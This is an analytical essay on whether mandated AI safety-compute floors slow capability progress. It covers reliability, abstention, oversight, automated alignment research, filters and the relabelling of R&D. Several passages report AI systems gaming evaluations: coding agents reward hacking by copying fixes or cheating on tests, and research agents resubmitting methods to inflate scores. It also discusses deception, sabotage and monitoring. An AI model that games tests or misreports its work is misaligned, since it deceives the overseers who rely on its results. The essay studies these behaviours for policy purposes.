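| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |

An agent that makes a fifth as many errors can handle tasks about five times as long. Since METR measures capability by the length of task a model can complete, work that only prevents mistakes can raise the score a lot. This ratio doesn't hold exactly for real tasks, because agents can often repair a mistake and one misunderstanding at the start can spoil every later step.

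Reliability also saves customers the work of checking. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that gets nine tasks in ten right can help someone who reviews its work, but may be unfit to work alone if nobody can predict which tasks it will fail. Suppose such an agent does 100 tasks and each result takes six minutes to check. If the customer can't tell which ten are wrong, checking them all takes ten hours. If the agent flags 20 doubtful results that include all ten failures, checking takes two hours, even though the agent solves no more tasks than before.

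Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions and made tools fail. They measured consistency of outcomes by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. Over two years, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

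Reliability research can make differential progress if reliability doesn't come automatically with capability, but it can also have a high spillover rate, χ. Where agents can already do every part of a job but rarely finish the whole job, a unit of compute spent on reliability might advance usable capability more than a unit spent on capability research, so χ could exceed 1. But developers already compete for these gains, so the extra reliability research that a floor adds would probably yield less.

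### Training models to admit ignorance

Developers can reduce false statements by changing what they reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model loses nothing by guessing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs 1 and "I don't know" earns r. A model with a chance q of being right earns 2q − 1 on average by answering, so it does better to answer only when

q > (1 + r) / 2

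The model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if r is 0, and when it is more than 70% sure if r is 0.4. *TIAR* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which a three-way reward reduced hallucination by 19.1%.

A higher reward for abstaining, r, prevents more false statements but also suppresses some correct answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports this tradeoff across several models and datasets. Moderate values of r prevented many wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

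Some training methods reduce hallucinations and also raise accuracy. *KARL* (2026) reports that earlier training to reduce hallucinations often made answers substantially less accurate, while its own method reduced hallucinations by 38.6% and raised accuracy by 4.0% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The method first trains the model for accuracy, then teaches it to abstain where it keeps making mistakes. The accuracy gain probably comes from the first stage, which is close to ordinary capability research.

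Abstaining can make an agent more useful even if it learns nothing new. Suppose the agent that gets 5% of its steps wrong could recognize four out of five of those steps in advance and ask a person. It would then get through 82% of 20-step tasks without an undetected error, and would ask an average of 0.8 questions per task.

### Reward hacking and instructions

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task. For example, a coding agent whose reward depends on passing tests may copy the published fix for a bug. Xiaomi's report on its model *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents doing this and notes that it can raise scores without improving task performance. Removing leaked solutions before training helps, but as agents improve they can find shortcuts nobody anticipated. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) therefore adds a system that monitors how the agent reached its result.

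Reward hacking, in which an agent passes tests by cheating, wastes training. If 50 of an agent's 100 attempts pass the tests and 15 of those cheated, 30% of the attempts that training reinforces teach it to cheat. A team that filters them out gets an agent that is more honest and better at programming for the same compute. Any developer that trains coding agents needs this work, whether or not safety research is mandated.

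Experiments in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) changed both models' behavior and their coding ability. Researchers rewarded cheating in two models, one with assigned rules and one with rules grounded in values. They then mixed in reinforcement learning based on a written constitution. The model with value-grounded rules went from solving 66% of problems to 82% on one coding benchmark, after its faulty tests were corrected. The model with assigned rules went from 49% to 57% on another. Mixing in ordinary chat training did not produce these gains.

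A developer with well-made training tasks might gain much less. On one benchmark, the two models cheated 0.5% and 6.4% of the time after standard coding training, compared with 52% and 13% after the training that rewarded cheating.

Staying within instructions is hard to separate from capability. In the customer service tests by Rabanser and colleagues, each company's most capable model also broke the fewest rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A developer could reduce such errors by improving the model's arithmetic. But an agent that stops to verify a customer's identity takes longer, and one that applies a rule too broadly refuses legitimate requests.

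*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post, supports methods that improve both safety and performance, because developers would adopt them for commercial reasons. The post describes a survey in which about 70% of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities. One reader objected that a lab still incurs an alignment tax if another method would have increased capability with fewer resources. This corresponds to a χ between 0 and 1, where the safety method makes the model more capable, but by less than capability research would have.

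### Judging work that is hard to check

Oversight research develops ways for people or weaker models to judge work they can't easily check. Nobody can quickly review a 3,000-line program, but a second model could list the five most suspicious passages for a person to inspect. Another method is to judge each step of an answer instead of only the result, so that a judge can find, for example, that a proof first goes wrong at its seventh step.

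All these methods produce a judgment, and a developer can use any sufficiently accurate judgment as a reward. A developer can therefore use a method for spotting bad research plans to train a model to write better ones. This would help most with work that has no simple automatic check. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes improving reward models to detect unsafe behavior across tasks. OpenAI could also use better reward models to train for the quality of ordinary work.

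However, rewarding individual steps has not proved essential for good reasoning. *The case for a negative alignment tax* treats OpenAI's o1 as the strongest evidence that such rewards improve both safety and capability, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero later learned to reason well without them.

A related problem is how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

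gap recovered = (method − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for methods to close the gap between a weak model's score and the score a strong model could reach with correct answers. Anthropic reports that the agents recovered 0.97 of this gap on a set of chat data, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. For example, if the weak model scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with correct answers, recovering 0.97 of the gap would bring the strong model to 79.4%.

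A method that worked as well on research or business strategy would let developers train models to surpass their human teachers. But researchers could calculate the 0.97 figure only because they had correct answers for the chat data, so it does not show that the method works where nobody has correct answers. A judge that is right on average can supply a useful reward for improving capabilities, but to guard against sabotage it must also catch rare and deliberate deception. Oversight research aimed at average quality will therefore tend to have a higher χ than research aimed at catching such deception.

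### How trust speeds up research

A developer can hand more research to its agents if it trusts them not to cut corners or hide failures. For example, a researcher who has 40 hours a week and must spend an hour checking each experiment limits the agents to 40 usable experiments a week. If better alignment makes it safe to check only one in four, the agents can complete 160, as long as the developer has enough compute.

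In Gan's equation, this would increase A(F), the productivity of research. A floor that takes ten points from capability research slows progress by 10.6%, and a 12% increase in research productivity would cancel that slowdown. Nobody has measured how much alignment work contributes to such an increase.

Trustworthy agents may also need less supervision by other AI systems. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. If safer models or better detectors cut this overhead to 10%, the same chips could run about 9% more agent work.

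Safety evidence has also become a condition for capability training at some companies. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and may extend the delay if safety and security don't improve enough by January.

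Under such conditions, safety research that produces the evidence two weeks earlier could bring the next model forward by two weeks, a large gain for perhaps very little compute. But a developer that had never adopted such a condition would gain nothing, because the condition causes the delay. A fixed waiting period would limit this kind of spillover. Amodei has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model may help build its successor, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

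Capability research speeds up when a developer trusts its agents, even if the trust is misplaced. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a plan in which agents build the safety case for each new generation and eventually take over most of the research. It warns that this could produce a convincing but wrong safety case, even if no agent intends sabotage. Such mistaken safety research would have a high χ and no safety benefit.

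### An experiment with automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether agents can find training methods that make models safer. They chose ten failures that benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, four agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 surveyed the literature, and five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. These five proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time on one chip, and shared results through a forum and a leaderboard.

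A separate system scored each trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so they had to improve on every benchmark. They never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

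The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost all of the longer simulated conversations, they did better than the untrained model. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The human baseline came from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to write a proposal. On the seven failures the humans worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

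The contest favored the agents because people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which benefited from chance. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. They also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

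In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying over 50 sets of training data on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best set, with around 2,400 examples, gave the model an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covers only the ten failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

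### Would the methods or tools transfer?

The training methods show little sign of direct spillover. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered scores on tests of knowledge, math or instruction following, so the successful ones roughly preserved capability, but a method that made the model more capable would also have passed. Many of the methods were variations on known techniques for a specific fault. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which offers little to someone trying to improve a model's programming.

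The tools are easier to reuse. Chen and colleagues have published their code, and someone could replace the deception benchmarks with coding benchmarks while keeping the literature survey, forum, leaderboard and cheating monitor. These parts seem to matter. In single runs on sycophancy, removing the forum lowered the share of the gap closed from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the survey lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. That easier feedback suggests the same setup would work at least as well for capability research.

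But capability teams may gain little from a tool they could easily build themselves, and Anthropic already uses AI for part of its research. A half-hour run on one chip is also a poor test of ideas for frontier training, because ideas that work on a small model may fail on a large one. A direct test would be to give a capability team the published system for a month and compare its progress with that of a similar team using the company's existing tools.

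Each agent costs about $4 an hour in model usage, so five working for 48 hours cost under $1,000, not counting the chips for training. A large floor could pay for millions of hours of such work. Most other safety research needs human researchers, who are scarce, so automated research is one of the few ways a developer could use a sudden increase in safety compute. The spillover rate of the added research may therefore depend heavily on what these agents do.

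If automation greatly reduces the resources that alignment training needs, a developer without a floor could move the freed resources to capability research. A binding floor would keep the compute in safety work, but it wouldn't keep the staff there. Nolan reports that Anthropic recently moved dozens of technical employees from model-building teams to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Such moves slow capability research at first, but people who learn to run automated researchers on alignment could later take those skills back to capability research.

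### Filters, security and revenue

Misuse filters add almost nothing to what a model can do. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security organizations. They are the same model, but Fable 5 has classifiers that pass requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. The filters also block some harmless requests. They may slow capability gains elsewhere by making it harder to train rival models on Fable 5's answers. *Behold Mythos!* reports that they also flag requests about building cutting-edge AI.

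Security measures can directly slow a developer's research. OpenAI wrote that isolating its research systems from the internet and from one another had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August, many of its workloads were still on hold because they did not yet meet the new standards.

Filters and security can make it possible to release a model. Anthropic at first judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public model of Fable 5's class, but it released Fable 5 less than three months later (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The filters intervene in under 5% of sessions, so most customers get nearly the full model. Other companies and governments apply similar conditions. OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).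 The US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of security concerns (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, 2026). In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). These cases are strong evidence that safeguards affect releases.

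The evidence that such releases bring in much more revenue is weaker. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives Anthropic's annualized revenue as $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion in April 2026 and $47 billion in late May. All of that growth came before Fable 5's release. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes it to demand for coding and, more recently, to the restricted Mythos model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that growth slowed in the third quarter, the first full quarter after Fable's release. Fable may still have brought in a lot of money, since nobody knows what revenue would have been without it, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for a time.

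The link from revenue to compute is even harder to measure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, while its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion. The company had $131 billion on hand, mostly from investors. One successful release would therefore affect chip purchases mainly by changing how much future revenue the company and its investors expect. Delaying a model doesn't necessarily deter investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced the training delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

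Suppose a release raises revenue by 20%, and revenue pays for a quarter of new chips. The developer then buys 5% more chips. If its total compute doubles every six months, half the chips it has after six months are new, so its total is only 2.5% higher than it would have been without the release. In the short run, a popular model may leave fewer chips for research because serving users takes chips too. Anthropic planned to drop Fable 5 from its subscriptions after two weeks unless it had enough capacity, which suggests that chips were already scarce.

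## Whether firms would steer required safety work toward products

A developer that has to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute needs many more qualifying projects, and under a plain floor the developer chooses them. A misuse filter, a better judge of research plans and a study of how models hide their intentions might all count equally, although they affect the company's products very differently. The spillover rate, χ, of the added research therefore depends partly on which projects the firm prefers.

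### Three ways to meet a floor

A firm can meet part of a floor by relabelling work it would have done anyway. Suppose a team trains a coding agent to stop inventing test results, and the company has always recorded the team's chips as product development. Once a floor takes effect, the company records them as safety research. The chips do the same work as before, so the floor has neither slowed capability research nor made anything safer.

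A firm steers when it chooses, among new projects that would satisfy the floor, those with the most commercial or capability value. For example, it might fund research on false statements in legal documents, which its law-firm customers complain about, rather than research on whether its agents would sabotage an experiment. The legal research may well make the model safer, but it also improves the product.

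A floor can also lead a firm to fund research that it would not otherwise have done, chosen for its safety value. Supporters of floors mostly have this kind of research in mind. It can still have capability spillovers, as the research on induction heads did, even though nobody chose it for that reason.

Firms would probably mix all three. Say a floor requires ten more points of compute, nominally from capability research. The firm relabels four points of capability research, puts four into steered projects with a χ of 0.4, and spends two on work with no spillover. Relabelled capability research has a χ of 1, since it advances capability exactly as much as it did under its old name. The average is then

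(4 × 1 + 4 × 0.4 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.56

By the rule of thumb, the offset is about 56%, most of it from relabelling. An estimate of χ based on the content of genuine safety projects would leave out that part.

### Why effort moves to what a rule measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents economists' standard model of this problem, in which an agent does several tasks for a principal who can measure only some of them. Its running example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

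In the simplest version, the agent's cost depends only on total effort, C(t₁ + t₂), where t₁ is effort on the measured task and t₂ is effort on the unmeasured one. An extra hour on one task therefore makes an hour on the other harder. If the principal pays only for t₁, effort on the unmeasured task earns the agent nothing, so the agent moves all effort to the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a building contractor whose attention to detail is essential but hard to measure, while anyone can see whether the job finishes on time. They prove that the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus for speed.

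When the two tasks compete less completely, some reward may be worthwhile. If the principal can measure the first task exactly and the second not at all, their result simplifies to

best reward for task 1 = B₁ − k × B₂

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of effort on tasks 1 and 2 is worth to the principal, and k is the effort on task 2 that each extra unit on task 1 displaces. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 12 and k is 0.5, the best reward for task 1, the measured task, is B₁ − kB₂ = 4, well below the 10 that an extra unit of effort on that task is worth by itself. If k is 1, the formula gives −2, so the principal should offer no reward.

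In a principal-agent model of a floor, the regulator is the principal and the developer is the agent. The regulator can measure how much compute goes to qualifying research, but has much more trouble measuring how much that research reduces danger. Every qualifying chip-hour earns the same credit, so the developer will choose among qualifying projects for other reasons. If those reasons are mainly commercial, the model predicts that the developer will steer the research toward its products.

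A compute floor could also displace safety work that uses few chips. Three researchers who spend a year working out how an AI might evade a test may need almost no compute, so their work does little to satisfy the rule. A firm short of qualifying work might ask them to supervise thousands of automated experiments instead. This effect, which k represents, could leave the firm with more safety compute but less careful thought about safety.

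If an employer can divide the work between two people, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving one the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards for results, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak rewards or none. An AI company could put reliability training under its product managers and give a separate group a budget that doesn't depend on product targets. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can encourage a task by making competing tasks less attractive. The AI Futures Project's publication rule would make capability gains less attractive.

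### Six projects

Suppose a developer has six possible safety projects, each of which would take 5% of its compute. The spillover rates are invented for illustration.

| Project | χ | Funded from |
|---|---|---|
| Stop coding agents from cheating on tests | 0.5 | Before any floor |
| Train a judge of research plans | 0.4 | 15% floor |
| Reduce false statements | 0.2 | 15% floor |
| Study how models represent goals | 0.1 | 25% floor |
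| Test agents for hidden sabotage | 0 | 25% floor |
| Improve a biology misuse filter | 0 | Not funded |

The firm takes projects in order of spillover, highest first, and already funds the work on cheating. A 15% floor makes it add the judge and the work on false statements, whose spillover rates average 0.30. Two projects drawn at random from the five it didn't already fund would average 0.14. A 25% floor makes it add four of those five, with an average rate of 0.175.

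If we use Gan's reference shares and assume that all the added compute is taken from capability research, the pace of capability progress changes as follows.

| Floor | No spillover at all | Random choice | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10.6% slower | 8.6% slower | 6.9% slower |
| 25% | 22.5% slower | 18.0% slower | 17.2% slower |

With a 15% floor, steering cancels 1.7 more points of the slowdown than choosing projects at random. With a 25% floor, the difference is only 0.8 points, because the firm has to take four of the five remaining projects and so has little choice. A 30% floor would require all six projects, which would make steering impossible.

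Steering matters more if some of the new safety compute comes from customers rather than from capability research. If firms steer, a 15% floor speeds up capability progress when capability research supplies less than 30% of that compute. If firms choose safety work at random, the threshold is 14%.

The added projects in the example have less spillover than the one the firm already funds, and there is reason to expect the same elsewhere. A firm that cares about capability and knows its options has already funded the safety projects that advance capability most. It would also have funded any project with a χ above 1, since that project would be better at advancing capability than ordinary capability research. Measuring the spillover from existing safety teams will therefore probably overstate what a floor adds, especially if the floor is large. But real firms misjudge their options, and a floor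 might push one into a field that turns out to be unexpectedly useful.

All of this assumes a fixed list of projects. If the firm persuades its regulator that general training in careful reasoning, with a χ of 0.8, is reliability research, the 15% floor adds the reasoning project and the judge. Their average χ is 0.6, compared with an average of 0.375 at the 25% floor. If four such projects fit the definition, the average is 0.8 at either level. A larger floor also gives the firm more reason to argue for a broad definition, because the next project on the original list is worth so little to it.

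A project's commercial value can also differ from its capability value. The misuse filter has a χ of zero, but the company may fund it first if it allows the company to sell a model it would otherwise hold back. The projects added under the 15% floor would then be the filter and the judge, with an average χ of 0.20. Revenue from the filter could still speed up research, but these rates don't include that effect.

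### A threshold for research spending in China

The closest large-scale precedent for a spending floor may be a Chinese tax break. Under the InnoCom program, companies whose spending on research and development (R&D) exceeds a set share of sales can pay income tax at 15% instead of the normal 25%. Since 2008 the threshold has been 6% of sales for small firms, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examines the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011.

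Firms clustered just above the threshold for their own size, which was 6% for small firms, 4% for medium-sized firms and 3% for large firms, but not at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms had separate low tax rates until 2008 and started to cluster only after losing them. Chen and colleagues used firms far from the thresholds to estimate how reported R&D would have been distributed without the program. They estimated that in 2011 the program raised average reported R&D among firms in the affected range by about 25% for large firms, 17% for medium-sized firms and 10% for small firms.

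Part of this was relabelling. Chinese accounts list R&D as a type of administrative expense, alongside office salaries and business travel, so a firm can relabel other costs as R&D without faking an invoice. Other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at the threshold, though they should not have changed much if firms above it had only done more research. For large firms, the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify.

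That drop alone doesn't measure relabelling, because firms that chose to qualify differed from those that didn't. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm decides whether to seek the tax cut, how much real research to do and how much to relabel. They fitted it to the data on large firms and estimate that 24.2% of reported R&D was relabelled. The share was 4.3% for a firm at the tenth percentile and 42.3% for one at the ninetieth, and firms with few good research opportunities relabelled the most. Real R&D still rose by 16.4% at the median firm that complied.

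The 24.2% is a share of all reported R&D, so relabelling made up a larger share of the increase. If AI developers relabelled at the same rate, and a floor raised reported safety research from 5% to 15% of compute, about 3.6 points of that 15% would be relabelled work. If all of the relabelled work were capability research, the actual share of compute spent on capability research would fall from 50% to 43.6%, and the slowdown before any spillover would be 6.6% instead of 10.6%.

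In the model, a bigger tax cut led to more real research but also to a higher share of relabelling. With a threshold of 6%, lowering the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points. A threshold could still work better than an ordinary tax credit where relabelling is common, because officials have fewer firms to check.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop in administrative costs may be legitimate. A firm might actually move resources from administration to research, or start to record research it had overlooked. When they assumed that a quarter of the drop was legitimate, their other main estimates hardly changed.

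### Evidence from Britain, Canada and the United States

Other tax systems show less relabelling, at least among larger companies. In their evidence review, *Tax Incentives for Research & Development*, Rao and Simcoe regard the Chinese estimate as a likely upper bound for countries with weaker incentives and stronger auditing. They cite a study of small Canadian firms that used a similar method and could not rule out zero relabelling.

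Britain's tax authority, HMRC, estimated that error and fraud made up 17.6% of R&D tax relief in 2021–22, based partly on detailed inspections of randomly selected claims (*Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024*, 2024). The rate was 25.8% in the scheme for small and medium-sized firms and 4.6% in the other main scheme. These figures include honest mistakes as well as deliberate relabelling. In an illustrative example from HMRC, an adviser persuades a small restaurant to claim for recipe development and keeps £1,600 of the £4,000 the restaurant receives.

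Britain then required more information with each claim and increased its R&D compliance staff from about 100 people to over 500. HMRC's provisional estimate of fraud and error for 2023–24 was 7.8%, and accounting firm BDO's *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims actually a success?* reports 5.9% for 2024–25. The timing suggests that checks help, though several rules changed at once.

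Firms also respond when R&D becomes more expensive. From 2022, American companies had to spread their tax deductions for domestic research over several years instead of taking them immediately. *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) compares companies whose financial year ended in December 2022, which the change affected at once, with companies whose year ended between September and November. R&D fell by 4.5% on average at the affected companies, and by 11.6% at the most research-intensive ones. Some of this fall may be relabelling in the opposite direction, as Lester suggests in an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2024) that companies wanting to keep investing may consider moving R&D expenses into a different category.

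Companies short of cash cut R&D, while the others largely maintained it and reduced share buybacks and capital investment. A wealthy AI developer might likewise pay for a floor by cutting spending outside capability research, which would lower the funding split and so raise the offset.

Evidence of steering is harder to find. According to Rao and Simcoe's review, Rao's 2016 study of American tax records found some evidence that firms favor research that qualifies for the tax credit. Cowx and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that the credit changes the type of research more than the amount. But Rao and Simcoe's review also reports that the study found the credit produced about $1.80 of research for each dollar of lost tax revenue, so firms seem to have both added research and changed its type.

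Companies also prefer work close to a product when they are free to choose. Only about a third of American business R&D is basic or applied research. The rest is development, which applies existing knowledge to commercial problems. Rao and Simcoe presume that firms favor development because research is riskier and takes longer. A safety study with no product in view is also risky and slow, so a firm adding safety work may lean toward development.

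### Where the comparison with AI fails

Tax data are much better evidence about relabelling than about steering. A government that subsidizes R&D usually wants companies to do more of it and welcomes any products that result, so it has no reason to record whether a firm chose the most profitable project that qualified. Cowx and colleagues could not see how individual companies changed their mix of projects. Chen and colleagues could tell research from administration but could not distinguish between kinds of research, and the choice between those kinds determines χ under a safety floor.

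The categories are also much easier to tell apart in the tax cases. An inspector can see that a sales manager's flight is not research. But safety and capability research use the same chips and often the same staff, and a training run to make an agent more reliable may belong to both. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) shows, in a model of tax reporting, that treating two activities differently is credible only if the authority verifies which is which. Verification would be harder for AI, so relabelling could exceed the Chinese rate.

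A regulator of frontier AI would have only a handful of companies to inspect, whereas China had hundreds of thousands of manufacturers and HMRC receives tens of thousands of claims a year. An inspector could spend months at each AI company and read the records of individual training runs, which should make crude relabelling difficult. Inspection would do less to prevent steering, because a firm that steers its safety work toward products is still reporting that work accurately.

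The InnoCom program was also voluntary, and 50 to 64% of the large firms that could have used it to cut their taxes did not. Those that joined were more productive and had better research opportunities than those that stayed out. A mandatory floor would bring in every firm, including those with few safety projects they consider worthwhile, and in China firms with poor research opportunities relabelled most. Frontier AI developers may also have more at stake than a tax bill if they fear falling months behind a competitor.

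### Who chooses safety projects at AI companies

Little public evidence shows how AI companies choose their safety projects. The available evidence suggests that senior management controls the amount of compute, while team leaders have considerable influence over how it is used. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, writes that OpenAI left its safety team with 1 to 2% of its compute after pledging 20%. Yet the heads of interpretability at Google DeepMind and Anthropic publicly set new priorities for their own teams, citing safety reasons. Both moved toward practical work, so a change of direction can bring research closer to products without any commercial pressure on the team.

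Anthropic's early work on RLHF looks more like steering. After the first round, a safety-minded group collected nearly all its new comparisons for helpfulness, which customers pay for, rather than harmlessness. The early models were too cautious, which was a good reason for some of this, but we can't distinguish that reason from a commercial one using the data.

The word "alignment" already covers a lot of product work. Ren and colleagues describe a complaint that the field has reduced human values to users' preferences about business tasks such as code completion and copy editing, and so mainly achieves "business alignment". They distrust intuitive arguments on either side and rely on data instead. Chatbot Arena scores had a correlation of 0.62 with general capability, and on MT-Bench some of the best base models, with no chat training, beat many chat models. A firm required to devote another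 20% of its compute to safety could use much of it for training on users' preferences, and might sincerely call that alignment.

Anthropic's spending disclosure is some evidence against widespread relabelling, since the company left mixed work out of its 6% figure. But it had no minimum to meet at the time, and a legal requirement of 25% would have given it a strong reason to count every mixed project.

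### Reasons steering might be weak

Many people who do safety research want it to succeed and would resist turning it into product work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people enjoy working up to a point, and within that limit they are willing, without a bonus, to divide their time however the employer prefers. A safety team on fixed salaries might therefore choose projects for their safety value. Arbel writes that all American labs have internal "safety factions" and that incentives could strengthen these factions' work.

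But a large floor would dilute these groups. A developer that quintupled its safety research in a year could not hire enough experienced safety researchers and would have to transfer people from capability teams, as Anthropic has recently begun to do on a smaller scale. Some would welcome the change. Others would keep their old projects and habits, and if their promotion still depended on product results, the multitask model predicts that they would favor work that helped products.

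Critics fear that companies would divert subsidies for safety research to capability work. Arbel replies that companies already have all the incentive they need to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to redirect a modest subsidy would be irrational, especially if exposure could embarrass them. This is a fair point about small subsidies and outright deception, and Arbel also proposes audits.

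The argument from reputation applies less well to a rule that reserves at least a quarter of all compute for safety research. That is a large share, and the rule takes it away from uses the firm prefers, so the firm has much more to recover. Steering also needs no scheme that could be exposed, because a manager with two legitimate safety proposals can approve the one the product team also likes. Reputation should therefore discourage relabelling more than steering. A company might even advertise the steered project, since customers can see the benefit.

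Liability gives firms their own reason to prevent harm. If a court makes a developer pay when its agent leaks medical records, research that prevents leaks saves the developer money. Arbel adds that practices adopted by leading companies can become the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases, so a firm that neglects them takes a legal risk. But people can sue most easily over failures of existing products, and research on those failures tends to be reliability research. Liability for a catastrophe is a weaker motive, because the damages could far exceed what the company can pay. The threat of lawsuits may therefore move safety work toward products while making those products safer.

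Fear of misaligned models could instead steer firms toward safety work with less product value. An agent that sabotages experiments or hides its failures harms its developer before it harms anyone else, and executives who take this seriously will pay for tests that no customer asked for. Suppose this concern leads the firm in the six-project example to meet a 15% floor with the judge of research plans and the sabotage tests, replacing the work on false statements. The average χ then falls from 0.30 to 0.20, and the slowdown rises from 6.9% to 7.9%.

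But the effect of that fear depends on its timing. A firm that was already worried before the floor took effect would have funded the sabotage tests by then, so the projects it added to meet the floor might be more commercial. A floor that arrives after a firm has become worried could therefore produce more spillover per added chip than one that arrives before, even though the firm's safety research as a whole is better chosen.

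## Rules on what counts as safety research

The amount of relabelling and steering possible under a floor depends on which work counts towards it. A regulator could count anything a firm labels safety research, or only narrow safety work, which has little use outside safety. It could also count mixed work, but give a project less credit the more it advances capability. Or it could drop the floor and cap capability research instead, leaving the firm to decide how to use its other chips.

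### Four projects under four rules

Suppose a developer could put 5% of its compute into each of four projects: RLHF to make a model more helpful, a tool for finding features, a test of a model's ability to hack, and a filter that blocks misuse. The spillover rates are hypothetical. Under the discount,

credit = compute × (1 − χ)

so five points of compute on a project with a χ of 0.6 earn two points of credit.

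| Project | χ | Credit if any label counts | Credit if only narrow work counts | Discounted credit | Under a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for helpfulness | 0.6 | 5 | 0 | 2 | Uses up the cap |
| Feature-finding tool | 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | Uses up the cap |
| Test for dangerous abilities | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | Exempt |
| Misuse filter | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Exempt |

The feature-finding tool is the hardest to classify, because one team might use it to look for deception and another to choose training data for math. A rule could count only the compute used to look for dangerous behavior, but the table assumes a strict regulator who would count none of it. The hacking test is borderline too, since capability researchers could reuse its tasks. The table's entry for the filter covers developing it, not running it on customers' requests.

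Suppose the rule requires ten more points of credit, and the firm picks the eligible projects with the most spillover first. If any label counts, it chooses RLHF and the tool. If only narrow work counts, it has to choose the test and the filter. Under the discount, RLHF and the tool earn six points together, so the firm also puts 4.4 points of compute into the test. The next table shows how much effective capability compute the firm loses, net of spillover.

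| Rule | Added safety compute | Loss if it all comes from capability research | Loss if half comes from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any label counts | 10 points | 6 points | 1 point |
| Only narrow work counts | 10 points | 9.5 points | 4.5 points |
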